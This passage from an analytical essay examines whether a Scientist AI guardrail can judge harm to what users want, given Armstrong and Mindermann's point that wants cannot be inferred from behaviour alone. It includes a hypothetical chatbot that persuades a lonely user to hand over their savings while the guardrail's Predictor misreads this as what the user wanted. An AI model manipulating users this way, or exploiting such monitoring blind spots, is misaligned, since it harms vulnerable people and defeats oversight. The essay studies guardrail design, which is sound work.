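What people say they want is useful evidence, but saying it is also behaviour. If the lottery player says "I want to be rich", the explanation in the third row still fits if we add that they wanted to say so. To learn from the statement, the system needs to assume that people often mean what they say about their wants. Brain data might help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only behaviour, and two people who behave identically could have different processes in their brains. But someone would still have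 to decide which of those processes count as wanting.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. But the agreement has limits. In studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and question order changed how people assessed their own values.

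These assumptions could come from ordinary language. In the 2025 talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out the meaning of a latent statement drifting during training, and suggested testing whether it still matched what a normal language model would say. For statements about wants, such a test would bring in the assumptions common in human writing. It would probably expose a Predictor that had adopted one of the last three rows. It would also favour the views of whoever wrote most of the text, for example on whether a gambler is making a mistake or enjoying a hobby.

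Some of those views are moral. Whether heavy drinkers are getting what they want or acting against their own wishes depends partly on what we think is good for them, so a prior that settles this question is value-laden in the sense used here. On openly moral questions, Bengio and colleagues write that if contested claims have right answers, Scientist AI is not guaranteed to converge on them.

The problem affects the guardrail whenever H involves what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. Under the hypothesis in the third row of the table, nobody ever acts badly by that standard. Suppose a chatbot persuades a lonely user to hand over their savings. A Predictor that gave most of its probability to that hypothesis would infer that the user got what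 they wanted, and the guardrail would let the conversation continue. If the user complained the next day, the Predictor would infer that they wanted to complain too.

The designers could avoid the issue by defining H without mentioning what the user wants, such as a user losing more than half their savings. Bank records would show whether that had happened, and the prior would matter much less. But the guardrail would also block advice to someone who is happily spending that much on a grandchild's education, and it couldn't distinguish them from someone losing the money unwillingly without an assumption about what each of them wants.
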